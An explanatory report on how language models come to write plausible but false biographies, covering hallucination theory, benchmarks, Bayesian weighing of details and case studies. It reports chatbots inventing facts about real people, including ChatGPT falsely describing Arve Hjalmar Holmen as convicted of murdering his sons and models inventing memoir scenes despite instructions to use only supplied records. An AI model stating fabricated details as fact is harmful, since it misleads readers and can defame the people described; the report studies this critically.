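# What a plausible but wrong biography shows about a language model's knowledge and understanding

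## How a language model comes to describe a person, and what a wrong description may mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text after training on a very large amount of writing, such as web pages, books and encyclopedias. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Many people use them to look someone up by typing in a name, and they get back a paragraph with a birthplace, a university, a career and perhaps a prize. Most of the details are usually right if the person is famous, but for a more obscure person the paragraph may mix true and false details in the same tone. A reader who does not already know about the person cannot tell from the text which details are false. People commonly call these false details hallucinations.

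Judging what a language model knows or understands from a biography it writes takes several steps, starting with working out how the model produces the text. Some readers skip these steps and take a wrong biography as proof that the model knows nothing about the person, or a smooth and correct one as proof that it understands its subject.

### From a name to a biography

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability, P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), to every token that might come next. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole biography is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it assigns higher probabilities to real text. Developers then train the model further to answer questions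 and follow instructions, but it still produces its answers one token at a time.

The text used in the first stage of training has no labels marking statements as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains why this causes more errors in some outputs than in others. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, but a model that has not learned a person's birthday cannot work it out from any pattern.

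Two kinds of pattern in the training text can make a word likely. The many texts about Marie Curie make "Warsaw" likely after "Marie Curie was born in". When the training text hardly mentions a name, the model has only broader patterns to draw on, such as what biographies usually say about people with similar names, in the same profession and period. The wording of the request also matters. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because that city so often follows "was born in". Such a detail is a plausible guess that fits similar people but rests on no information about this person. Models also seem to learn the broader patterns first. When Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial biographies for *How do language models learn facts?*,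 the models learned the overall distribution of birthplaces and employers well before they linked any of them to individuals.

Predicting the next word does not necessarily limit a program to guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that people also speak one word at a time. They attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, regardless of the order in which it produces words.

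### Memory and search

Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. A biography written that way may be little more than a paraphrase of a few web pages, so a correct date in it is evidence that the system can find and read a page. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights, without a search tool or a supplied document. A test of that knowledge has to turn search off, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an answer came from the weights or from the search.

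Test designers routinely test a model's memory separately from its use of search. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains a thousand short questions to be answered without tools, such as the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim and the university where David Hibbett took a bachelor's degree. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses one set of questions to test memory and another to test models with a search tool, and the two sets rank models differently. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 30.6% correctly from memory and 73.2% with search, while GPT-4.1 answered 51.5% and 64.6%. Because the two sets contain different questions, the gap between a model's scores does not measure how much search helps, but the results do show that a model can be good at looking up answers and poor at remembering them. Developers still publish memory results for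 newer models. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5.1, when answering from memory, declined fewer questions than its predecessor and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

### One false sentence and five ways to arrive at it

Marit Eikhaugen is an invented person. Suppose that she exists, that someone asks a chatbot about "the Norwegian marine biologist Marit Eikhaugen" with search turned off, and that it writes:

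> Marit Eikhaugen (born 1948) is a Norwegian marine biologist known for her work on cold-water corals. She grew up in Tromsø and took her doctorate at the University of Bergen in 1979.

To check this biography, a reader first has to split it up, usually into atomic claims, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information and can be marked true or false. The second sentence alone contains three: Eikhaugen grew up in Tromsø, she took her doctorate at the University of Bergen, and she took it in 1979. Each claim has to name its subject, because "She took her doctorate at the University of Bergen" is true of many women when read outside the paragraph.

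Suppose a former colleague checks only the university and finds it wrong, because Eikhaugen took her doctorate in Gothenburg. The claim is then a hallucination, which here means a false or invented statement presented as fact. Researchers do not agree on the term's definition. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Calling the claim a hallucination does not explain how the model came to produce it.

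The model may have learned nothing about Eikhaugen. The prompt supplied a nationality and a profession, Bergen is a well-known centre of marine research, and the model would have guessed the rest. In a real case, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, without web search. They got three different titles, all wrong and all plausible for a computer scientist. Telling a model to answer only if it knows does not reliably help. DeepSeek-V3, given that instruction, was asked for Kalai's birthday three times and gave three different dates, all in the wrong season. In the same paper, Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that for arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after the first stage of training should be at least the share of such facts that occur exactly once in the training text.

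A model may also learn only some of the facts about a person. The weights may hold Eikhaugen's field, her decade and her corals but not her university, so the model guesses the university. The true details then make the false one more believable. ChatGPT's answer about the Kalai dissertation may be an example of partial learning, since it gave the year as 2002 instead of 2001. But the year may equally have been a good guess at when a researcher of that generation finished, and we can't tell which from a single answer.

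The model may instead have learned that she studied in Gothenburg but failed to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model usually supplied it when given the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two in each direction (for example, from the person to the university and from the university to the person). The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they could not recall between a quarter and a third of them without writing out their reasoning first. The models had more trouble recalling obscure facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, the stored share fell only from 99.5% on the most visited pages to 94.5% on the least visited, while the share of stored facts that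 it could recall directly fell from 84.6% to 63.3%.

These figures may not apply as well to a minor scientist, because every fact in the test came from Wikipedia, which developers favour as training material. A model may never have learned anything about a person without an article there. A paragraph of context might also let a model infer a fact that it had not stored, although the researchers screened out details that were easy to guess. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined 500 cases per model in which models had named the wrong university for a United States senator. For the Llama models, the correct university was commonly present in a large web corpus that stood in for their training data, so missing data is an unlikely explanation for those errors. This does not show whether the models had failed to store the fact or failed to retrieve it.

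A claim that is false of one person may be true of another with the same name. If a historian called Marit Eikhaugen took her doctorate in Bergen, the claim is true of the historian and false of the biologist. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) collected 500 names that each belong to several Wikipedia entries, 4.6 on average, and used them to elicit biographies in which every claim is true of somebody but not all are true of the same person. *Molecular Facts* (2024) calls the place where such a text switches from one person to another the "entity switch point". A checker who looks up each claim by name alone will find support for all of them. Search does not remove the problem either. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave models documents about different people with the same name, and the models often merged the people.

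Finally, the source may have been wrong. A conference programme once put Eikhaugen's doctorate in Bergen, other pages copied it, and the model learned the error. *HALoGEN* found signs of this in computer code, where between 38% and 72% of the non-existent software packages that a model named appeared somewhere in the corpora examined. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that conflicts with the training data or the prompt, so an error learned from a source does not count. Its example of an error that is not a hallucination is a model with training data up to 2023 naming Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. This definition is better for somebody who wants to know whether the model learned its material, though the broader one suits a reader, who meets a false statement either way.

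The sentence about Bergen is identical in all five cases, so a reader who wants to tell them apart has to compare other sources, ask which Eikhaugen is meant, or reword the question. Kim and colleagues propose rewording as a general test, and treat the information as accessible if any version of the question brings out the right answer. The test is useful but lenient, because Norway and Sweden had few universities in 1979, and a model that guesses thirty times among a handful of candidates will probably name Gothenburg at least once.

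### True without knowledge

If Eikhaugen had taken her doctorate in Bergen, the model would have made the same guess for the same reasons, and the sentence would have been true.

This also happens outside invented examples. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where the children's author came from, or it may have guessed from the sound of her name. Saynova and colleagues re-examined 1,209 correct completions by an older model, GPT-2 XL, which earlier researchers had treated as cases of recall. They judged that 510 probably rested on surface cues like the sound of a name, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised. Current models store far more facts, so these proportions won't apply to them, but their correct answers may also be guesses. A correct birthday is better evidence of knowledge than a correct country, because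 a blind guess at a birthday is right once in 365 tries, while a country guessed from a surname is often right.

Philosophers have their own reasons for not counting lucky guesses as knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares five philosophical definitions of knowledge and works out what each would require of a language model. Crispin Sartwell, who requires only true belief, excludes the lucky guess because a guess is not a belief. As Fierro and colleagues read him, Robert Nozick excludes it because it has no justification.

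### Fluency, accuracy, knowledge and understanding

The paragraph about Eikhaugen is fluent, meaning that it is grammatical, well ordered and in the right tone for an encyclopedia. Kim and colleagues remark that current models are "fluent by default", so fluency is useless for telling good output from bad. Fluency is a property of the text, and so is factual accuracy, which means that the text's claims agree with the world or, in practice, with a source the checker trusts.

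A workable definition, close to that of Calderon and colleagues, is that a model knows a fact about a person if it can state the fact without search, under different wordings and in either direction (from person to fact or from fact to person), and does so because of information about that person, not because the answer was easy to guess. This is stricter than much earlier research, which counted a fact as known once a model had filled in one blank correctly. A model may complete one sentence about the capital of Germany with "Berlin" and a reworded one with "Hamburg", and it seems odd to say that such a model knows the capital. How well a model knows a subject then depends on how many of the important facts it knows in this sense.

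In this report, a model understands a subject to the extent that it can use the facts it knows to draw conclusions, notice when a new claim does not fit, and answer questions that no text it has seen answers. If it gives Eikhaugen's birth year as 1948, it should question a claim that she supervised doctoral students in 1965. Some theories of understanding require more, and some philosophers doubt that any performance of this kind would be enough.

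A language model can state facts correctly when asked for them directly and still fail to apply them when a question depends on them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates in questions about scientists, and separately asked them for the two facts that decided each choice. One Claude configuration got both facts right for 76% of the questions but still chose wrongly in 19% of those. These wrong choices made up 61% of all its errors.

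A reader can tell from a description alone that it is fluent, but needs an outside source to check whether it is accurate. Knowledge and understanding are properties of the model, and a model that lacks them can write the same sentence as one that has them. The question is which of these four properties (fluency, accuracy, knowledge and understanding) anyone can infer from the description alone, and how confidently.

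## Cases in which the people described checked the text

The subject of a biography can usually tell whether each claim about dates, places and jobs is true, even when no published source would settle the matter. Marit Eikhaugen could check all of the paragraph about herself, while a former colleague might know her university but nothing about her childhood, and a stranger might find no article to compare it with. Researchers check a model's claims against answers they call the ground truth, and for a person who isn't famous, there is rarely a better source of those answers than that person.

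One person's case can show that a kind of error occurs, but not how often. Estimating the rate would require many people, chosen before anyone saw what the models wrote about them. Staufer and Morehouse (2026) took a step towards this in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* with a tool for checking what models associate with a person's name. They audited eight models and ran three studies with residents of the European Union.

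### One researcher and 33 biographies

In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a French software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, tested what language models write about him. Between April 2025 and February 2026, he sent each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the errors in the answer himself. He used the companies' programming interfaces instead of their chatbot websites. These interfaces normally search the web only if a developer asks for it, so the answers probably came from memory. Monperrus knows of nobody else with his name, so the errors are unlikely to come from confusing him with someone else.

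Of the 33 models in his results table, 13 made no errors. The other 20 made at least 96 between them. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, made nine, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, made at least ten. Many of the errors concerned his education and early career:

| Detail | Truth | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 1981 | 1978 |
| Year of doctorate | 2008 | 2007, 2009 |
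| University of doctorate | Rennes 1 | Bordeaux, Lille |
| Doctoral supervisor | Jean-Marc Jézéquel | Mireille Ducassé |
| Dissertation topic | Model-driven software engineering | Debugging, genetic algorithms, program analysis, aspect-oriented programming |
| Postdoctoral position | TU Darmstadt | McGill, Gothenburg, Inria and others |

Nearly all of these errors could be true of some other French software researcher, so even a colleague in the same field might not notice them. Bordeaux and Lille are French universities, Inria is the French national institute for computing research, and Ducassé is a real French computer scientist. Each wrong doctoral year is off by only one. Three models' biographies included a European Research Council grant that Monperrus never won, and Grok 4's also wrongly listed him as a Distinguished Scientist of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional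 body. Two credited him with GenProg, a well-known program-repair tool that other people wrote.

A few errors required information beyond the profile of a typical researcher. Grok 3 credited Monperrus with a tool called AstOrGen, and he did write one called Astor. A DeepSeek model credited him with RepairThemAll, which his former students wrote without him. These models had probably learned something about Monperrus in particular and got it slightly wrong.

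Different models also made the same mistakes. Models from xAI and OpenAI both included the European Research Council grant, and models from Google and Alibaba both dated the doctorate to 2007. Someone who checked one chatbot against another might have taken the repetition as confirmation, although the models may have made the same likely guess.

The 13 models without errors did not necessarily know Monperrus's life well. If knowledge explained their results, larger models should have made fewer errors, because they generally store more facts. But GPT-4o mini made no errors, while the larger GPT-4o made two. GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, also made none. Gemini 3 Pro, which had stored almost all the facts in the Wikipedia test by Calderon and colleagues, made four: it got the year and topic of the doctorate wrong, placed Monperrus at McGill in Montreal and invented a name for his research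 group.

A model can avoid errors by writing less. GPT-5 nano gave the shortest answer and gpt-oss-20b the longest, about eight times as long. Suppose that gpt-oss-20b made ten errors and that GPT-5 nano made errors at the same rate per line. GPT-5 nano would then average 1.25 errors in an answer of its length, and if errors occur at random, about 29% of such answers would contain none. So its answer could have been free of errors even if it were no more reliable than gpt-oss-20b. Monperrus counted the errors but not the correct claims, so his results do not give factual precision, the share of a text's claims that are right.

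A model can also decline to write a biography, as one large Qwen model did when it answered that there was no widely recognised figure called Martin Monperrus. Monperrus agrees, since he does not consider himself a public figure, but points out that the answer was useless as a biography. Other models, including GPT-5, wrote a biography and referred the reader elsewhere for reliable details.

Brevity probably doesn't explain all of the error-free answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no errors in a biography with six sections, covering topics from his academic career to his open-source work. However, sections on "teaching and mentorship" or "professional service" leave plenty of room for statements that are true of almost any professor. To find out what the model knew, somebody would have to count the specific claims it got right.

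The test has other limits. It covers one person and one answer per model, and a second answer might have had different errors. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave Adam Kalai suggest this. Where possible, Monperrus set the models to pick the most probable word each time, which reduces this variation but doesn't show what the models would do with a slightly different prompt. His paper is also inconsistent. The abstract gives the number of models as 29, not 33, and lists the GPT-5 family among the error-free models although GPT-5.1 made two errors. GPT-4 has eight errors in the text and seven in the table, and the Qwen model that declined is missing from the table. Small differences in the ranking therefore mean little, but these problems don't cast doubt on the individual errors, which Monperrus is well placed to recognise.

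Monperrus also tried to automate his checking. He gave five models the list of false claims he had found and asked them to spot these claims in the biographies. Gemini 3 Pro found 88% of them, and 99% of the claims it flagged were ones he had marked. GPT-4o mini found only 34%, and three quarters of the claims it flagged were not ones he had marked. The models worked from his list, so even the best could recognise only errors he had already found.

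### A model-written memoir

Heather Renze had far more text to check in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026). In 2025 she used ChatGPT to draft a gift book about her life, with 366 first-person entries and almost 199,000 words. Each entry described a scene from her past and drew a lesson from it. She gave the models a template, two sample entries containing some personal facts, and a quotation for each day, but not her memoirs or other records. She could not establish what else about her the conversations contained.

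In July 2026, before publication, agents built on Anthropic's Claude compared the main scene of every entry with records that had played no part in the drafting. These included two memoirs and about 353,000 words of Renze's published writing and talks. The agents gave each scene one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records confirm the scene | 12 | 3.3% |
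| Weak | Real people or setting, invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the records to support it | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The records show that a claim is false | 19 | 5.2% |

Renze's main figure is that 354 of the 366 scenes (96.7%) failed verification. The records disproved something in only 19 entries. A scene could fail verification and still be true, since a conversation over dinner may leave no trace in a memoir. Renze could presumably have settled many of these cases from memory, but she ruled on only four points. One of her rulings overturned the agents, which had flagged true statements about her education as false. Monperrus avoided this problem by judging every answer himself.

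Several false claims were close to true ones. Renze had lived on a sailboat in Mexico, and up to four entries described her as an ocean sailor. She had survived a serious car accident as a teenager, and up to five entries described one in adulthood. Other entries mentioned children she does not have. Most of the 12 verified scenes came from her public career, such as joining the software company Evernote as its eighth employee, or were stories she had told in public for years. Even the verified scenes are weak evidence of what the models had learned in training, because the facts may have been in the sample entries or elsewhere in the conversations.

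To check the verdicts, Renze had two raters from another model family each judge a random sample of 60 entries. One failed 58 entries and the other failed 59, close to the original result. They matched the first auditor's exact verdict less often, in 63% and 82% of cases. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as a real setting. For example, one entry said Renze worked 80-hour weeks at Evernote. She certainly worked there, but no record mentions the hours. The first auditor called this entry unverified, and both raters called it weak.

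Newer models did no better on the same task. Renze gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 the template and quotations for 60 of the days, and none of their 120 scenes passed. When GPT-5.4 also received relevant excerpts from her records, with instructions to use only what they supported and to say when it did not know, 10 of its 60 scenes passed. The other 50 failed, so providing true material did not stop the model from adding to it.

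The book's format explains part of the failure, because it called for a personal scene every day, and a model with no suitable scene had to invent one or break the format. A model that invents a touching memory for a gift book might still decline to answer a direct question about the same event, so the 96.7% is not an error rate for factual questions. The evidence for that figure also comes almost entirely from language models judging other language models, which could make the same mistakes. A language model drafted the paper as well, and an earlier version wrongly attributed the verdicts to humans until an outside review caught the error. The safest finding is that a model can place scenes with no support in the records among a person's real employers and homes, and can do so hundreds of times in one book.

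### Arve Hjalmar Holmen and the invented murders

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the answer, two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder a third. Nobody has accused Holmen of a crime, but he comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap between the two sons in the story is close to the real one. These details come from the complaint that noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed for him with the Norwegian data protection authority.

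The invented parts follow the pattern of news reports about a Norwegian murder, with a shocked community and the country's usual maximum sentence. The correct family details are harder to explain. ChatGPT might have garbled a real case, as Microsoft's Copilot did when it described the German court reporter Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes he had only written about. But The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing connecting Holmen's name with a murder. Drowning figures from Norway's sea rescue society, Redningsselskapet (2021), also show no obvious real-life basis for the story. They list six drownings in Norway in December 2020, all of men and none in Trondheim's county, though the count might leave out murders.

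Holmen may have supplied some of the details himself. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that he had made several searches that day, including one for his brother, and that they had produced several other false stories. noyb acknowledged that these searches could have influenced the answer. ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries information between chats, was off, but the model's input still includes earlier messages in the same chat. If Holmen had mentioned Trondheim or his sons there, the model would not have needed any knowledge of him to include them. noyb published only a screenshot of this answer, so outsiders can't check whether he did. It also said, without giving evidence, that users of other accounts could reproduce the story, but The Decoder could not reproduce it with ChatGPT or four other chatbots.

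Chance is a better explanation for the correct details in Holmen's story than it first appears. About one Norwegian in 25 lives in Trondheim, and three children are all boys about one time in eight. If a model had already settled on three children and guessed a city in proportion to its population, it would get both the city and the children's sexes right about once in 200 tries. Millions of people use ChatGPT, so some who look themselves up will receive a false story with several correct details, and they are the most likely to complain and to appear in the news. Such complaints therefore can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT invents crimes.

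Searching the training data could settle whether the model had learned anything about Holmen, but the person described has no practical way to do this. In the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), which concerns another person's complaint, OpenAI explained that it has no index for finding data on a particular person. It can search for an exact identifier, such as an email address, but this would miss other mentions of the person. It found no match for the complainant's email address. Holmen could therefore be certain that the story was false but had no way to find out where the details about Trondheim and the three sons came from.

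ChatGPT stopped giving the story after it began to search the web for people's names, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), but the model's weights may still be the same. noyb wants OpenAI to delete the false output and retrain the model to be accurate about Holmen. If the model made up the story when asked, however, its weights may contain no stored version of it to delete, only a tendency to produce such stories. The Irish regulator has since taken over as lead authority, and in November 2026 noyb still listed the case as pending.

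## How much a right or wrong detail says about what the model knows

A guess would match Holmen's city and the sexes of his children about once in 200 tries. A reader also needs to know how often a model that had learned something about Holmen would get the same details right, because a correct detail is evidence of knowledge only if knowledge makes it more likely than guessing does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, combines the two rates.

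### Weighing one detail

Take two explanations of the paragraph about Marit Eikhaugen. Under the first, K, the model's weights hold information about her in particular, though perhaps not every fact. Under the second, G, the model has nothing on her and guesses from her type, meaning her nationality, profession and period. For a detail D, Bayes' rule in odds form is:

P(K | D) / P(G | D) = P(K) / P(G) × P(D | K) / P(D | G)

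The left side is the odds that the model has information about her after the reader checks the detail. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the check. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the check's result (right or wrong) if the model has that information, divided by its probability if the model is guessing.

The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. The generic detail is that Eikhaugen taught at a Norwegian university, and the rare one is the name of her doctoral supervisor.

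| Detail | Right with knowledge | Right by guessing | Effect on the odds if right | Effect on the odds if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught at a Norwegian university | 95% | 60% | 0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6 | 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125 |
| Doctoral supervisor | 80% | 1% | 0.80 / 0.01 = 80 | 0.20 / 0.99 ≈ 0.2 |

Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that the model has information about Eikhaugen. Naming the right university raises this only to 61%, while naming the right supervisor raises it to 99%. A wrong supervisor lowers it to 17%, and a wrong university lowers it further, to 11%, because any information the model has about her should include roughly where she worked.

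So naming the right supervisor multiplies the odds by 80, while naming the wrong one only divides them by five. When a lucky guess is very unlikely, the factor for a wrong answer is close to the share of informed models that would also get it wrong. Here that share is 20%, which is probably too low for a minor scientist. Even strong models often fail to recall what they have stored about obscure subjects, as Calderon and colleagues found, and a model's training data may include several facts about a person but not the supervisor's name. If an informed model would name the supervisor correctly only 30% of the time, a wrong name hardly changes the odds, multiplying them by about 0.7, but a right name still multiplies them by 30.

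How much a correct rare detail shows depends heavily on how often a model could guess it. Norway cannot have had many professors of marine biology in the 1970s. If a model that always named the best-known one would be right 10% of the time, the factor falls from 80 to 8. A careful test therefore needs a guessing baseline, the score that someone could reach from a person's name, occupation and period alone. The result also depends on the starting odds. For someone who hardly appears on the web, a reader might start at 1 to 20, and the correct supervisor (with the original factor of 80) would bring the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

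The chatbots all gave wrong titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, but an exact title is so rare a detail that even an informed model might miss it. The universities they named are better evidence. Kalai and colleagues report that ChatGPT correctly placed the doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, while DeepSeek named Harvard and Llama named MIT. If an informed model names the right university 90% of the time, and a guess among leading American computer science departments is right 15% of the time, ChatGPT's answer multiplies the odds that it is informed by six. The other two answers each multiply the odds for their own model by about 0.12. ChatGPT had probably learned something about Kalai, even though it got the title wrong.

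Marking details only as right or wrong also discards evidence. Grok 3 gave the name of Monperrus's tool Astor as "AstOrGen". That counts as an error, but a model guessing only from the kind of person he is would almost never produce a name so close, so the near miss raises the odds that the model knows something about him.

### Several details together

Generic details tend to be right or wrong together, so a reader can't multiply their ratios as if they were independent. Once a model has guessed that Eikhaugen had an ordinary academic career in Norway, it can add that she held a doctorate, published in international journals and supervised students, and all of this will probably be true. Ten correct generic details would multiply the odds by about 100 if they were independent, more than the correct supervisor does, but by only 1.6 in the extreme case where they count as one.

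The calculation should use the probability of getting the second detail right given that the first is right. Suppose a guesser has a 25% chance of getting Eikhaugen's doctoral university right and the same chance for her first employer, while an informed model has a 90% chance for each. If the two details were independent, getting both right would give a factor of (0.90 / 0.25)² ≈ 13. But many people take their first job where they studied. If a guesser who has the university right then gets the employer right 70% of the time, the second detail adds a factor of only 0.90 / 0.70 ≈ 1.3, and the two together give about 4.6.

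Errors also depend on each other. A model that has named the wrong university will tend to pick a supervisor who taught there, so the second error adds little evidence of ignorance. Correct rare details can share a source too. If one web page gave both Eikhaugen's supervisor and her thesis title, a model that states both has shown that it learned that page, which may be all it knows about her.

Besides K and G, another possible explanation is that the user supplied the detail earlier in the chat, as Holmen may have done. If there were a 5% chance that the user had already typed the supervisor's name and that the model would repeat it, an uninformed model would be right about 6% of the time instead of 1%, and the factor of 80 would fall to about 13. This is one reason to run such tests in a fresh chat with a short prompt.

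### Why training produces plausible falsehoods

None of this explains why a model gives a date or a university for a person it has no information about. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain conditions, a model trained to predict text well must invent facts at some minimum rate, even if every statement in its training text is true.

Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working as intended. But a program that writes whole sentences like this on its own will nearly always write false ones, because it has no information about who ate what. It can be excellent at predicting such sentences and still be useless as a source of facts about what people ate.

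The proof covers only arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication year of *The Shining*, 1977, as another example. Kalai and Vempala contrast arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as 572 < 120523, which a model can get right without having seen that inequality.

Suppose that the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and that 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. About 200 of the next 1,000 statements from the same source would then give a birthday that the training text lacks, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. The reason is that if we remove one of the original statements at random, the remaining 999 lack that birthday only if the removed statement was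 one of the 200, which is a 1 in 5 chance.

A calibrated forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen, so rain falls on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A language model calibrated in a similar sense must give at least about 20% of its probability to birthday statements that were not in its training data, because that is how often such statements occur. But it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each new person are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

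The unavoidable errors are about birthdays that the training text lacks, not the 200 that it mentions once. A model could memorise all 200, but their number indicates how many others are missing. A model that has never read about Eikhaugen faces such errors about Eikhaugen, whatever it has memorised about other people. Some evidence suggests that rarely mentioned subjects are similar in practice. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models treat nonexistent concepts much as they treat rare ones.

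For n training documents, Kalai and Vempala's simplest version of the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The theorem assumes that the model writes without a prompt, and that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, each containing at most one fact, with all these facts true. The possible falsehoods must vastly outnumber the facts, or the third term makes the bound uninformative. Given the training text, all unseen statements must also be equally likely to be true, although another version of the theorem relaxes this. The bound cannot be much higher in general, because a simple program that memorises the training facts and otherwise picks unseen statements at random is almost calibrated and errs at roughly the once-seen rate or less.

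### Recognising and producing true statements

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues derived the bound in another way, by comparing the task of producing true statements with the seemingly easier task of recognising them. Their derivation also allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know".

Imagine a quiz in which half of the items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods, drawn evenly from all E of them. Any language model can take this quiz. Count it as accepting a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/E, and as rejecting it otherwise. If V is the number of valid statements, then:

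error rate ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − V/E − δ

Here the error rate is the probability that the model's output is false. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

The proof treats accepted falsehoods and rejected truths separately. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the quiz, but the model gives any falsehood it accepts a probability above 1/E, so it produces that falsehood more than twice as often as the quiz contains it. Now suppose the truths it rejects make up 10% of the training text, and so 5% of the quiz. If the model is calibrated, about 10% of its output must also lie below the 1/E threshold. True statements can fill at most V/E of this, because there are only V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest of that 10% is false, which is about twice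 the 5% quiz error.

When the training text lacks people's birthdays, the model can only guess on quiz questions about them. The text would have been the same whatever those birthdays were, as if the dates were drawn at random after training. The model therefore gets about half of these questions wrong, and doubling that error rate means that almost everything it produces about such birthdays is false. Its overall error rate is then at least about the share of missing facts, which the once-seen share estimates.

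The result requires δ to be small, and ordinary pretraining, the first stage of training, tends to keep it small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, multiplying all their probabilities by one constant would improve its predictions, and training should find an improvement that simple.

For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%, the theorem gives:

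error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the once-seen share, W is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and N is the number of training examples. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. That minimum is approximate. With the same once-seen share, 364 wrong dates per person and no miscalibration, the formula gives a minimum of about 18% for 100 million training examples, about 8% for one million, and none for 10,000. The capitals of countries all appear many times, so s is zero and the theorem sets no minimum for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

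The term 2/W connects the theorem to the odds calculation. If only three universities were plausible for a Norwegian marine biologist, W would be 2, the correction would be 1, and the bound would vanish. With 100 plausible supervisors, the correction is only about 0.02. The theorem therefore gives a meaningful bound for rare details, which a model can seldom guess, but not for generic ones. Real biographies contain both. Kalai and colleagues can fit a whole biography into their framework only by counting it as one error if it contains any falsehood. A biography with one wrong date then counts the same as one with ten invented jobs.

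Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with very simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before. They trained these on film facts (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year) and varied how often the facts recurred. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, false output rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose.

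Miao and Kearns found the same tendency in small language models trained on invented biographies. In one model, repeating 5% of the training examples late in training made calibration worse and cut false output by about 40%, as the theory suggests. But the exact relationship varied with the model and the data, so nobody can use the once-seen share to predict a particular chatbot's error rate.

### Models that decline to answer

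A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and declines all others. Kalai and colleagues give both examples and conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, the models that come out of pretraining. A model that avoids errors by declining to answer can't be calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it produces unseen facts less often than they occur in real text. GPT-4 became less calibrated after its later training, although OpenAI measured a different kind of calibration, using multiple-choice questions.

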